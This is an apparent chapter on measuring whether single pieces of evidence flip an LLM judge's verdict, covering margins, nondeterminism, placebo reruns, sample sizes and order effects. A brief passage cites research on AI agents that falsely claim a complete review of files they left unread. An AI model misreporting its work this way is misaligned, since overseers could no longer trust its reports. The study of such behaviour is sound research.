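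Across 972 pairs of answers and 100,668 judgments of altered versions, each additional 0.1 of margin (the distance of the probability from 0.5) multiplied the odds of a flip by 0.47. At that rate, the odds of flipping are about a twentieth as high for a verdict at probability 0.95 as for one at 0.55. When two tests are excluded, 30% of the verdicts below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. Lukassen and colleagues cite a steeper pattern for one of the models, Jev, when the two answers swap places. In that test, 46% of its verdicts below 0.6 flipped, but only 3 of 1,293 at 0.9 or above. Random variation explains little of this, since in *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) the probabilities of five such models moved by less than 0.04 on average when the same request was sent twice.

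The two tests that were set aside also flipped confident verdicts. In one, the better answer included an invented citation. In the other, an answer was rewritten in an emotional tone, and when that was the better answer, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. In the additive model, these cues outweigh the margin of a confident verdict. The rewrites may also have made the answers less clear, in which case some of the flips were reasonable.

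In the same data, a cue often shifted the probability without changing the verdict. Under four of the cues, this happened to the median model on 19 to 24% of the prompts, counting only shifts above 0.10, and flips were about equally common. A test that recorded only flips would therefore have missed roughly half of the cases in which the cue had a clear influence. Lukassen and colleagues tested irrelevant cues, though, rather than removing evidence. There is good reason to expect close verdicts to be more fragile in a removal test too, but the figure of 0.47 depends on the strength of these particular cues and shouldn't be applied to removal tests.

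How often a change flips a verdict also depends on which cases the experimenter picks. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026), four models from OpenAI and Anthropic chose between inspecting safety evidence and deploying a system at once, in 900 scenarios with five runs each. Some scenarios offered a named report, some required the model to search for a report that might exist, and the rest had only general background records. Across matched scenarios of different types, the decision stayed the same in 74 to 97% of cases, depending on the models and the types compared.

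Tafveez then selected cases in which a model had skipped the evidence and an edit could plausibly change its decision. When the edit replaced the background records with a report to search for, 48 to 80% of the decisions flipped, with 25 cases per model. The edit also reworded the statements about probability and severity, so the mention of a report may not be the only cause. Even so, the gap between the two results is what one would expect if most scenarios were far from the threshold and the selected ones were close to it. A flip rate means little unless the experimenter also reports how the cases were chosen and, if possible, how close they were to the threshold.

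### Dropping the most influential data

Statisticians face the same problem when they ask whether a study's conclusion depends on a few observations. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, measure the largest change in a result from dropping at most a share α of the data. Trying every subset is impractical, because a dataset of 400 observations has more than a billion subsets of four, and at one second per analysis the search would take over 33 years.

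Their shortcut gives every observation a weight of 1 and treats dropping it as lowering the weight to 0. Calculus gives the rate at which the result changes with each weight. The method ranks the observations by this rate, picks those whose removal should push the result furthest toward reversal, and adds up their predicted effects. It then repeats the real analysis once without them, so any reversal it finds is certain, but it can miss others. For a judge that added up log-odds, the shortcut would be exact, since each item's rate would be its log-odds weight *w*.

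One example is a trial of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The trial estimated that access to loans changed business profits by −4.55 dollars per fortnight, with a standard error of 5.88. Dropping one household changed the estimate to +0.4. Dropping 15 changed it to +7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, a statistically significant result in the opposite direction.

Broderick and colleagues trace this fragility to a ratio. By their approximation, dropping a share α of the data can overturn a conclusion when

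Δ / σ ≤ *T*.

Δ is the change needed to reverse the conclusion and corresponds to the margin. The noise σ measures how much the influence of single observations varies, scaled so that the standard error is roughly σ divided by the square root of the sample size. *T* depends on how extreme the most influential observations are and can't exceed √(α(1 − α)), or about 0.1 when α is 1%.

A larger sample shrinks the standard error but doesn't change this ratio. An estimate five standard errors from zero in a sample of 40,000 would pass any significance test, but its ratio is only 5/√40,000 = 0.025. If the influences follow a bell curve, *T* is about 0.027 for α = 1%, which exceeds the ratio, so dropping the right 400 observations would reverse the sign. Similarly, a regulator with a mixed record doesn't make its verdict much more robust by collecting ten times as many reports with the same mixture.

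Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, applied the method to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. A statistical model uses the votes to give each language model a score, and the chance that one beats another depends on the difference between their scores. Dropping 2 of 57,477 votes (0.003%) changed the top-ranked model. In both votes, a user had preferred a much lower-ranked model to one of the two leaders.

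When Huang and colleagues dropped 1% of the votes at random instead, or about 575, the top model stayed on top in 77 of 100 trials. On the other ranking sites and sports leagues they examined, the leader stayed on top every time. The Chatbot Arena ranking was fragile mostly because the gap between the top two models was narrow. Changing the winner took 38 dropped votes after the researchers removed every comparison involving the second-placed model, and 63 after they removed the models in second to fifth place. In MT-bench, a ranking that uses 80 carefully written questions and expert voters, changing the winner took 92 dropped votes out of 3,355 (2.7%).

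A removal test on the biopsy report falls between the random and the worst case, because an investigator picks that report for its content. If the investigator instead searches all 1,000 reports for one that flips the verdict, they are looking for the worst case, and finding such a report teaches them more about the margin than about the report.

### Thresholds inside the tree

A layered judgment can have thresholds at earlier stages as well as at the final verdict. Suppose nine judges vote in groups of three, and each group passes on only its majority decision. The votes for and against withdrawal split 2–1, 2–1 and 0–3. Two of the three groups favour withdrawal, so the final verdict is "withdraw", although only four of the nine judges voted for it. If any one of those four changes sides, the verdict reverses.

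A single count of all nine votes would give "keep" by five to four. Changing any one of the five votes against withdrawal would reverse that verdict, while changing a vote for withdrawal would widen the margin. In the grouped procedure, only the four votes for withdrawal are decisive, so no vote is decisive in both procedures, even though the judges and their opinions are the same. Removing one of those four votes instead of changing it would leave its group tied at 1–1, and the result would then depend on the rule for ties.

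The distortion grows with the number of layers. In the medicine case, if every summary showed only whether at least six of its ten inputs pointed to liver damage, and the final judge applied the same rule, 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 suitably placed reports out of 1,000 would be enough to withdraw the medicine.

When groups of judges vote yes or no, passing up each group's number of yes votes gives the same verdict as counting all the votes together, but passing up only each group's majority can change it. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, went through all 512 ways in which nine judges in three groups of three can vote, and passing up only the majorities changed the verdict in 54 of them. If each judge errs independently 20% of the time, the verdict is wrong in 3.02% of cases with majorities and 1.96% with counts. The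 final judge receives three messages either way, but each count takes two bits instead of one.

Summaries in words can hide a threshold of the same kind. Suppose each of the ten second-layer summaries mentions a danger only if the log-odds from its own reports exceed 1, and all ten groups stand at 0.4. Together they add up to 4, a probability of 0.98, yet every summary reports no convincing sign of liver damage. Removing one report from such a tree will almost never change the verdict, because the final judge sees a difference only if the removal moves that report's group across the threshold. A summary that states how strong the evidence was ("four possible cases, none confirmed") keeps some of the information a vote count would, though no wording preserves the total exactly.

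### When a close vote is worth checking

Close verdicts flip most easily, so they seem the best ones to check. Krishnamaneni and Kurni used the same nine-vote model to find out when checking them helps. Each judge is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in 10% of cases a shared problem, such as the same misleading source, raises this to 80%. A verifier that is wrong 2% of the time can replace the majority's verdict. Without any checks, 11.57% of verdicts are wrong. Checking the votes that split 5–4 or 6–3, about a quarter of all cases, lowers this to 7.93%, while checking the same share at random lowers it to 9.06%.

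Checking close votes loses its advantage if the shared problem is more severe. When the problem misleads the judges 90% of the time, checking close votes leaves 9.98% of verdicts wrong, and random checks leave 9.41%. The best policy then starts with the unanimous votes, which are wrong about 24% of the time, and leaves 6.73% of verdicts wrong. These percentages are exact calculations on invented votes, so they won't carry over to real judges, but the mechanism probably will. If nine judges vote for withdrawal because they all read the same garbled summary of the biopsy report, the nine-vote margin doesn't protect the verdict, because correcting that summary can change all nine votes at once.

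Real model judges share many of their errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev and another typed decision model with ordinary language-model judges on 5,003 judgments of essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already rated. When Jev was wrong and most confident, 96.0% of the other judges' verdicts repeated its error, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Passing each decision model's uncertain verdicts to one of the cheaper language-model judges would have improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with the cut-off chosen in hindsight. A regulator who wants a second opinion on a close withdrawal would therefore probably gain more from someone who reads the original reports than from another model that reads the same ten summaries.

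## Telling a real flip from a judge's run-to-run variation

If the regulator deletes the biopsy report, reruns the judgment once and gets "keep" instead of "withdraw", the deletion may not have caused the change. To find out, the regulator has to know how often the verdict changes when the judgment is rerun on the same evidence.

### Why an unchanged judge changes its verdict

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each one, it computes a probability for every possible token and usually draws one at random. The temperature setting controls how often less probable tokens are drawn. At temperature 1, the model uses the probabilities as computed, so a judge can reach different verdicts on the same input through sampling alone. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable token.

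On shared servers, outputs can differ even at temperature 0 because of rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 gives 1, but 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) gives 0, because adding 1 to −10²⁰ rounds back to −10²⁰. A provider's servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the software adds numbers. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding error can determine which one the model writes. Every later token depends on that choice, so a judge that explains its reasoning before giving a verdict can end up with a different argument and a different verdict.

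In a post quoted by Willison (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab named varying server load, which changes the batch size, as the main cause of differences between identical runs. The lab rejected the common explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, because the operation for which that order would matter is usually absent. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a summary of the work by the software vendor Morph, 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs. All the outputs matched once the lab used low-level programs that give the same result whatever the batch size. The experiment establishes the cause for that setup, because removing the effect of batch size removed the variation.

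The causes of run-to-run variation in commercial judges are still conjecture. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, lists batching, differences between the machines that handle a request, and routing in mixture-of-experts models. Such models pass each token to a few of many sub-networks, and the choice can depend on what other users send at the same time. Ayyagari could observe the judges only from outside and treats all three as hypotheses.

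### How often verdicts change

Ayyagari ran four judges ten times on each comparison, at temperature 0 and with a fixed model version. One of the tests was Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts on which a judge reads two models' answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Comparing ten models with the same baseline on every prompt gave 5,000 comparisons. For the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two runs on the same comparison gave different verdicts 4.9% of the time.

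That average comes entirely from the 12.5% of comparisons on which the verdict changed at least once in ten runs. On those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Rates varied across judges and benchmarks, from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of these figures are lower bounds, because Ayyagari did not prevent the provider from returning stored answers to repeated requests. If the provider did this more often for some models than others, that would explain part of the range.

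Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge*, gave two small OpenAI judges 29 questions with two good answers each and ran every comparison 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the runs differed from the majority verdict. For the median question, the share was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but for each judge it exceeded 20% on 8 of the 29 questions. At temperature 0, the averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%.

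Yorke (2026) found a higher rate in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, using a newer version of Arena-Hard and answers from two models. GPT-4.1 judged each pair in both orders at temperature 0, and the two verdicts were averaged to give a win, a tie or a loss. When Yorke repeated the procedure unchanged, 21.2% of the outcomes changed, but the overall score moved by only about one point out of 100. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes almost cancelled out. That cancellation helps someone ranking models but not a regulator with a single verdict.

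*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested a relatively consistent judge, Claude Opus 4.8. The judge classified reports by AI agents that had left some assigned files unread, deciding whether each report admitted the gap, omitted it or falsely claimed a complete review. Over eight runs on identical input, its verdicts were unanimous in 705 of 774 cases (91.1%). A single verdict differed from the majority about 2.3% of the time.

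These percentages measure different things. The last column of the table shows the value each measure would have if every case got one verdict in 80% of runs and another in the other 20%.

| Study | What it counts | Reported | For an 80/20 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayyagari | Pairs of runs that disagree | 4.9% | 32% |
| Yagubyan | Runs that depart from the majority | 13.6% | 20% |
| Yorke | Outcomes that differ between two runs | 21.2% | 32% |
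| Smyth and colleagues | Cases with any disagreement in eight runs | 8.9% | 83% |

If one verdict has probability *p* and the other 1 − *p*, two runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.32 for *p* = 0.8. All eight runs agree with probability of about 0.8⁸ = 0.17. Unanimity becomes rarer with each additional run, so the 91.1% unanimity rate over eight runs would probably have been lower over fifty.

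The cases and procedures differ too. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality and shuffled their order between runs, so order may cause some of the variation. Yorke's two models were almost evenly matched, whereas Ayyagari's ten were all compared with an early version of GPT-4, which probably made more of the comparisons lopsided. Close contests raise the rate because verdicts near the threshold change most easily. Averaging two orders also raises it slightly, because a tie in one order and a slight preference in the other count as a win. When Yorke counted these as ties, the rate fell from 21.2% to 19.3%.

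GPT-4.1 was much steadier when asked for a verdict without any reasoning. In Yorke's four setups without reasoning, 2.0 to 7.0% of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with 17.7 to 21.2% when the judge reasoned first. This fits the idea that small differences grow as a judge writes. But the instructions also changed in other ways, and in one of these setups the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, so the steadier judge also distinguished between the answers less often. A regulator can't rely on any of these rates and has to measure its own judge's variation on its own record.

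### False flips

Suppose the regulator tests 40 reports by removing each one and rerunning the judgment once. None of the reports matters, but reruns of the unchanged record depart from the recorded verdict 5% of the time. The expected number of false flips is 40 × 0.05 = 2, and the probability of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87.

Testing all 1,000 reports this way would produce about 50 false flips, so if one report really was decisive, it would be in a list of about 51. The problem is much worse if the recorded verdict was the rare one, because reruns would then differ from it 95% of the time, and about 38 of the 40 irrelevant reports would look decisive.

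A single rerun can also miss a decisive report. If removing the biopsy report lowers the probability of "withdraw" from 0.95 to 0.4, one rerun without it still has a 40% chance of returning "withdraw", in which case the regulator would conclude that the report made no difference.

### Comparing two proportions

The remedy is to run both conditions many times. Write *p*₁ for the share of placebo reruns that end in the original verdict and *p*₀ for the share without the item. With *n* runs of each, the standard error of the effect is

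√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*],

and the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives an approximate 95% confidence interval. In the earlier example (17 of 20 runs against 4 of 20), the effect was 0.65. Its standard error is 0.12, and the interval runs from about 0.42 to 0.88. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference.

An interval that excludes zero shows that the report influenced the verdict. To call the report decisive, the regulator also needs evidence that the two shares lie on opposite sides of one half. The Wilson interval, which is suited to small samples, is 64 to 95% with the report and 8 to 42% without it, which supports this. Five runs would rarely be enough, since even 0 out of 5 is compatible with a true share above 40%.

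Some decisive items are practically impossible to detect. For the fall from 52% to 48% mentioned earlier, it would take nearly 5,000 runs in each condition to show reliably that either share differs from 50%. In such a case, the regulator can say only that the verdict is close to even and the report has at most a small effect.

Yorke reruns the judge with unchanged instructions and subtracts the resulting variation from the measured effect. Telling the judge to put accuracy first changed 26.9% of outcomes, but rerunning it with the old instructions changed 21.2%, and rerunning it with the new ones changed 19.3%. Subtracting the average of those two rates leaves 6.7 points, so about three quarters of the apparent change was ordinary variation.

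For a single record with two possible verdicts, this excess is the square of the difference between the two proportions. Two runs from different conditions disagree with probability *p*₁(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₀(1 − *p*₁). Subtracting the average disagreement within the two conditions, *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀), leaves (*p*₁ − *p*₀)². A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 gives an excess of 0.16, and a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 gives 0.04. The difference itself is easier to read and shows the direction of the change.

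### The paired placebo in ReplayRCA

A benchmark that builds in the placebo is described by Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*. It tests how well models diagnose the failures of AI agents working in the simulated back office of an online shop. When an agent fails a task, the diagnosing model reads the whole run, picks one step and proposes a replacement action. The software restores the exact state before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the same agent continue, five times in all. It then repeats the procedure with the agent's original action, which is the placebo. The score is

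share of successes with the replacement − share of successes with the original action.

In one failed run of 44 steps, the agent had not sent the customer a complete email about compensation. Seven diagnosing models rewrote the email at step 43. With each rewrite, the agent succeeded in 5 of 5 continuations, compared with 1 of 5 placebo runs in which it repeated its own email, so each model scored +80 points. Another model changed the amount of a refund at step 42. The agent then failed in all 5 continuations, compared with 3 successes in 5 placebo runs, so that model scored −60. Without the placebo runs, its correction would have looked useless instead of harmful.

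Five runs per condition are too few to settle a single case. If the replacement makes no difference, the probability of a gap at least as large as 0 successes out of 5 against 3 out of 5 is 0.17 by Fisher's exact test. The benchmark gets its precision from averaging over 62 failures.

Subtracting the placebo removes many successes that the intervention didn't cause. When Canale and Soulis replayed the agent's own action at a random step, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time although nothing had changed. After they subtracted the paired placebo, the score was −0.6 points, close to the zero expected when nothing changes.

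They also calibrated the cases beforehand by replaying each candidate run five times, unchanged, from its first irreversible action, such as a refund. They kept failures that turned into successes at most 20% of the time, and successes that recurred at least 80% of the time. This left 103 of 143 runs. The 62 remaining failures had succeeded in only 3.5% of the calibration replays, compared with 27.7% of replays from random steps. The chance of recovery evidently depends on where a replay starts, and some of the selected runs may have been unlucky in their five tries. Either way, a baseline measured once at the start can't replace a placebo run at the point of the change.

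A regulator could similarly calibrate by rerunning the unchanged record and testing individual reports only if at least 80% of runs give the same verdict. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it excludes close cases, where a single report is most likely to change the verdict. It would be better to keep those cases and rerun them more times.

### How many reruns

The number of runs needed depends mostly on the size of the effect. For a two-sided test with significance level *a* and an 80% chance of detecting the effect (its power), each condition needs roughly

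*n* = (*z* + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)².

Here *z* is the cut-off on the bell curve that leaves *a*/2 in each tail, and 0.84 is the corresponding value for 80% power. At 5% significance, *z* is 1.96. If removing the biopsy report lowers the probability of "withdraw" from 0.8 to 0.4,

*n* = 2.80² × (0.16 + 0.24) / 0.16 ≈ 19.6,

or about 20 runs with the report and 20 without it.

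Testing 40 reports at 5% significance would still let two irrelevant ones pass on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. At 0.05/40 = 0.00125, the chance of any false positive among the 40 is at most 5%. The cut-off *z* rises to 3.23, and the number of runs needed per condition to about 42.

| Fall in the probability of the verdict | Runs per condition, one item | Runs per condition, 40 items (Bonferroni) |
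|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 0.4 | 20 | 42 |
| 0.8 to 0.6 | 79 | 166 |
| 0.8 to 0.7 | 291 | 613 |

Halving the effect means the test needs about four times as many runs, while correcting for 40 items only about doubles the number. The formula is an approximation, and an exact test would need several more runs in the top row.

Holm's method gives the same protection with less loss of power. It ranks the results by *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the item had no effect. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. Canale and Soulis applied it to the 78 comparisons between their 13 diagnosing models. The top model was significantly better than the ninth-placed one before the correction, but none of the 78 differences was significant after it.

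Reruns also help identify the majority verdict, because a single run may return the minority one. In Yagubyan's data, averaged over all the questions, a single run agreed with the majority verdict from 50 runs 86.6% of the time. A majority vote of 3 runs raised agreement to about 90%, and 11 runs were needed for 95%. On the 15 less stable questions, 15 runs were needed for 90%, and even 50 did not reach 95%.

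If a judge returns "withdraw" with probability 0.8 on each run, the binomial distribution gives a 99% chance that most of 11 runs will return "withdraw". If the probability is 0.55, that chance falls to 63%, and raising it to 95% takes about 270 runs. A regulator could therefore start with a few runs and add more only if the verdicts are almost evenly split.

### Variation from the summaries

In a layered judgment, both the summaries and the final verdict can vary between runs. Suppose the first-layer summary mentions the biopsy finding in half of its reruns, and the final judge orders a withdrawal 95% of the time when the summary mentions the finding and 5% of the time when it doesn't. If the summaries are stored and only the final judge is rerun, it gives the same verdict about 95% of the time. If the summaries are regenerated each time, the verdict is "withdraw" in only half of the runs.

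Write *q* for the probability of "withdraw" given one particular set of summaries. The variance of the verdict then splits into two parts:

total variance = average of *q*(1 − *q*) + variance of *q*.

In the example, this gives 0.25 = 0.0475 + 0.2025, so about four fifths of the variation comes from the summaries. Rerunning only the final judge would miss that part.

This is why every rerun, including placebo reruns, has to regenerate the whole path. If the regulator rewrote the path once after deleting a report and then asked the final judge for 20 verdicts, all 20 would depend on the same set of generated summaries. They might split 19 to 1 only because those summaries kept or dropped a finding by chance.

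A path rerun reuses the stored outputs of the other branches, which removes their variation from both conditions. Fixing the seed, the starting number for a random-number generator, makes the generator repeat the same draws. This can remove the remaining randomness, but only on suitable software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes an open-source system that combines a seed for each request with programs whose results don't depend on batch size. The system gives the same output when a request is rerun, even above temperature 0, with an average slowdown of about 34%. Thinking Machines Lab had reported a 61.5% slowdown for its own version.

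Hosted models offer less control. Smyth and colleagues found no way to set a seed in the commercial tools that ran their agents. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three judges graded 15 exam answers at temperature 0, where changing the seed should make no difference. Across three seeds, Claude 4.6 Opus was almost perfectly consistent, but the scores from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro had average standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.39 points, respectively, on a ten-point scale.

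A single comparison isn't enough, even if the judge is perfectly repeatable. Deleting any report changes the probabilities used to sample tokens, so the verdict may flip with some seeds and not others. The regulator should therefore repeat the test with many seeds. At temperature 0 on a fully repeatable system, changing the seed has no effect, but the regulator can instead delete various irrelevant reports to see how often trivial edits change the verdict.

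### What repetition cannot fix

More reruns reduce random error but not consistent bias. If a judge orders a withdrawal in 90% of runs because it overrates mildly raised liver enzymes, a thousand runs will only give a more precise estimate of that rate.

In a study by Akarajaradwong and colleagues, three examiners and 26 language models graded the same answers to questions from a mock Thai bar exam. Three of the answers reached the correct conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. One examiner gave them 1 or 2 points out of 10, while the other two gave them 6 to 8. Of the 26 models, 22 gave these answers an average of at least 5, and none consistently followed the strict examiner. The closest model gave two of them 1 and 0.5 points but gave the third 5.5. The official grading rules don't specify whether the strict or the lenient grading is right, so the result doesn't prove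 the models wrong. But it shows that when judges share a tendency, rerunning one or adding more of the same kind may never produce a view that a qualified person holds.

The wording of the instructions can have a similar effect. Yagubyan gave two judges ten questions under two sets of instructions with the same meaning and ran each combination 20 times. The majority verdict differed between the two wordings for 5 of the 20 judge-question pairs. More runs under either wording would mostly have confirmed the majority verdict already found for that wording.

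Placebo reruns share the judge's bias, so subtracting their results from those of a removal test doesn't reliably correct for that bias. If a judge gives no weight to biopsies, removing the biopsy report will have no effect on the verdict, however strong the finding is and however many times the test is rerun.

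## The order and grouping in which the evidence is read

Deleting a report also changes how the remaining reports are grouped. Suppose the biopsy report is number 137 of the 1,000. If the investigator deletes it and divides the other 999 into tens again, the first report in each later group moves into the group before it. This changes 87 of the 100 groups, and the rerun has to redo 97 calls instead of three. Any of the new summaries could flip the verdict, whatever the biopsy report contained.

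Keeping the original groups prevents this, but some summarising systems have no fixed groups. One method in *BooookScore* (2023), a paper on summarising whole books, merges as many consecutive summaries as fit within a length limit, so even a slightly shorter summary can move the boundary between groups.

Within a fixed group, deleting a report still shortens the input and moves every later report forward by one place. The change of position is the more serious problem, since shortening the input by a single report probably matters little. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) shows that longer inputs lower accuracy even when the padding is blank space, but such experiments add far more text than one report. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), padding exam questions with neutral text to about 4,000 tokens lowered a small model's accuracy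 only from 59.1% to 57.5%.

### How often a new order changes the answer

Position effects arise partly because most language models process text from left to right, so each token can draw only on earlier ones. In *Lost in the Middle* (2025), a left-to-right model trained to recall lists favoured the beginning, while T5, which processes its input in both directions, did not. The paper links favouring the end to training tasks that depend on recent information.

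Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, gave 18 models that handle text and images the same material in six orders and counted the questions on which the six answers were not all the same. When they shuffled evidence passages, answers differed on an average of 41% of questions. The steadiest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed its answer on 13%. They also ran two Gemini models six times on an unchanged order at temperature 0. On medical questions with retrieved passages, the two models' answers varied in 11% and 15% of cases without reordering and in 20% and 21% with it. More than half of the apparent order effect was therefore run-to-run variation.

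Reordering the evidence changes more outcomes when a judge can stop reading early. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, turned 1,050 published case reports into sequences of findings. After each finding, a model either chose one of ten diagnoses or waited for more. The researchers then reordered only the findings that came before the evidence was sufficient. Across nine models, this changed 29.0% to 52.9% of final outcomes, including cases where a model gave a diagnosis in one order but not the other.

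Much of that came from models that submitted a diagnosis early, when they had read different findings in the two orders. Among pairs where the model reached the point of sufficiency in both orders, and so had read the same findings, 6.2 to 20.6% had different outcomes for eight of the nine models. The ninth reached that point in only seven cases. This lower range is a better guide to the medicine case, where the final judge reads all ten summaries before ruling. The probabilities these models gave the ten diagnoses were nearly the same in both orders, so small differences in support were apparently enough to change the outcome.

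The range was even wider for legal arguments. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed. Twenty judge set-ups read the facts with an AI-written argument for each party, then read them again with the parties in reverse order. Reversing the order changed the winner in 11 to 58% of trials.

For a baseline, Suttle and Lillis measured how often each judge gave its most common answer when it read no arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger reasoning budget did so in 97% of runs. At that rate, two runs on the same case would disagree 3% of the time if all the variation came from evenly split cases, and 6% if every case varied equally. Reversing the order changed 18% of this judge's results, so order probably made a difference. The corresponding Gemini 3.1 Pro set-up gave its most common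 answer in 92% of runs, which implies 8 to 15% disagreement. Reversing the order changed 11% of its results, so ordinary variation could explain the whole effect for that judge.

Some recent models hardly react to order in short, controlled scenarios. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) had 13 models choose between two conflicting accounts. Changing the order of the text shifted one model's choices by 44 percentage points and another's by 39 in the opposite direction, but GPT-6 Sol's by only 0.2. Changing the stated times of the events instead shifted GPT-6 Sol's choices by 99.8 points. A regulator whose reports must be read in sequence would therefore benefit from putting dates in them, although not every model relies on dates as much as GPT-6 Sol does.

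### Position preference and general instability

If the winner changes when the parties swap places, the judge has chosen either the party presented first both times or the party presented second both times. Write *f* and *s* for the shares of trials in which these happen. Then

share of trials that change = *f* + *s*,

share of verdicts for the party presented first = ½ + (*f* − *s*)/2.

These equations distinguish two kinds of judge in Suttle and Lillis's results. Mistral Small 3.2 changed the winner in 35% of trials, and the party presented first won 35% of the verdicts. That gives *f* ≈ 3% and *s* ≈ 32%, a strong preference for the second position. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning changed the winner in 58% of trials, but the party presented first won 51% of the verdicts. That gives *f* ≈ 30% and *s* ≈ 28%, so its verdicts were very unstable but favoured neither position. Eight of the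 20 set-ups had a statistically significant preference, three for the first position and five for the second.

*BayesJudge* (2026) sorts verdicts in a similar way after swapping the two texts being compared. Of the verdicts from Claude Haiku 4.5 that depended on order, 87% favoured whichever text came second. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 48% favoured the second text, 27% the first, and 25% had no clear pattern.

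A judge's consistent preference for one position can distort a removal test in a predictable direction. If the judge favours the last report and the biopsy report comes last, deleting it removes the finding and also moves another report into the favoured position. An investigator can cancel this bias by putting each report in every position equally often. If the verdict changes with the order but favours no position consistently, there is no single bias to correct, so the investigator has to sample many orders and state how much the results vary.

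Rerunning the judge on one fixed order reveals neither problem. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B had the most repeatable verdicts of the judges tested (0.992, where 1 is perfect) but also one of the strongest position biases. Such a judge would do extremely well in placebo reruns despite its bias.

### Adding items one at a time

Order can affect which item seems decisive even if the judge has no position bias. Suppose a judge starts at log-odds of 0, adds each item's weight as it arrives, and orders a withdrawal once the total exceeds 1.1 (a probability of 0.75). The biopsy report weighs 0.9, a cluster of jaundice cases 0.7 and a set of raised enzyme readings 0.3.

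| Order of arrival | Running total | Item that flips the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy, jaundice, enzymes | 0.9, 1.6, 1.9 | Jaundice |
| Biopsy, enzymes, jaundice | 0.9, 1.2, 1.9 | Enzymes |
| Jaundice, biopsy, enzymes | 0.7, 1.6, 1.9 | Biopsy |
| Enzymes, biopsy, jaundice | 0.3, 1.2, 1.9 | Biopsy |
| Jaundice, enzymes, biopsy | 0.7, 1.0, 1.9 | Biopsy |
| Enzymes, jaundice, biopsy | 0.3, 1.0, 1.9 | Biopsy |

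The final total is 1.9 and the verdict is "withdraw" in every order. However, the biopsy report is decisive when it comes second or last but not when it comes first. The enzyme readings, which have a third of the biopsy report's weight, are decisive in one order.

A removal test on the full record treats every item as if it had arrived last. In this example, only the biopsy report is decisive under that test, because removing it leaves a total of 1.0, while removing either of the other two items leaves at least 1.2. The result of an insertion test depends on what the judge has already read, so the investigator should state which items were present. Averaging an item's contribution over all orders of arrival gives its Shapley value, a measure from game theory.

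In systems that keep a running summary, the effect of a piece of evidence also depends on when it is read. The second method in *BooookScore* has a model read one chunk at a time and rewrite a single summary after each. If every rewrite kept a given fact with probability 0.99, a fact from the first of 100 chunks would survive the 99 later rewrites with probability 0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 0.37, while a fact from the last chunk would go through no later rewrites. The biopsy report could therefore change the verdict if inserted at the end but not if inserted at the beginning.

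### Controls for rearrangement

Replacing a removed report with filler keeps the later reports in place, but the choice of filler can affect the result. Feng and colleagues added either a repeated finding or an irrelevant remark, such as one about the weather, at the same point in a case. The model's next response differed between the two versions in 5.5 to 34.4% of comparisons. Zhang and colleagues found that irrelevant text can also change the effect of order. That effect fell from 42 to 16 percentage points in one model and from 27 to 12 in another, but rose in a third.

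Blank space is a risky filler. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, it lowered accuracy to 36.0%, while neutral words of the same length left it at 57.5%. A label such as "missing line" shows the judge that something is gone. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), that label improved models' scores at spotting omissions by 41.9% on average. An investigator should therefore try at least two ordinary-looking fillers and check that the result holds for each.

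When the groups are fixed, deleting the biopsy report shifts only the later reports in its own group. To measure the effect of that shift, the investigator can again delete a different report for comparison, this time one next to the biopsy report, so that almost all the later reports move exactly as they did when the biopsy report was deleted.

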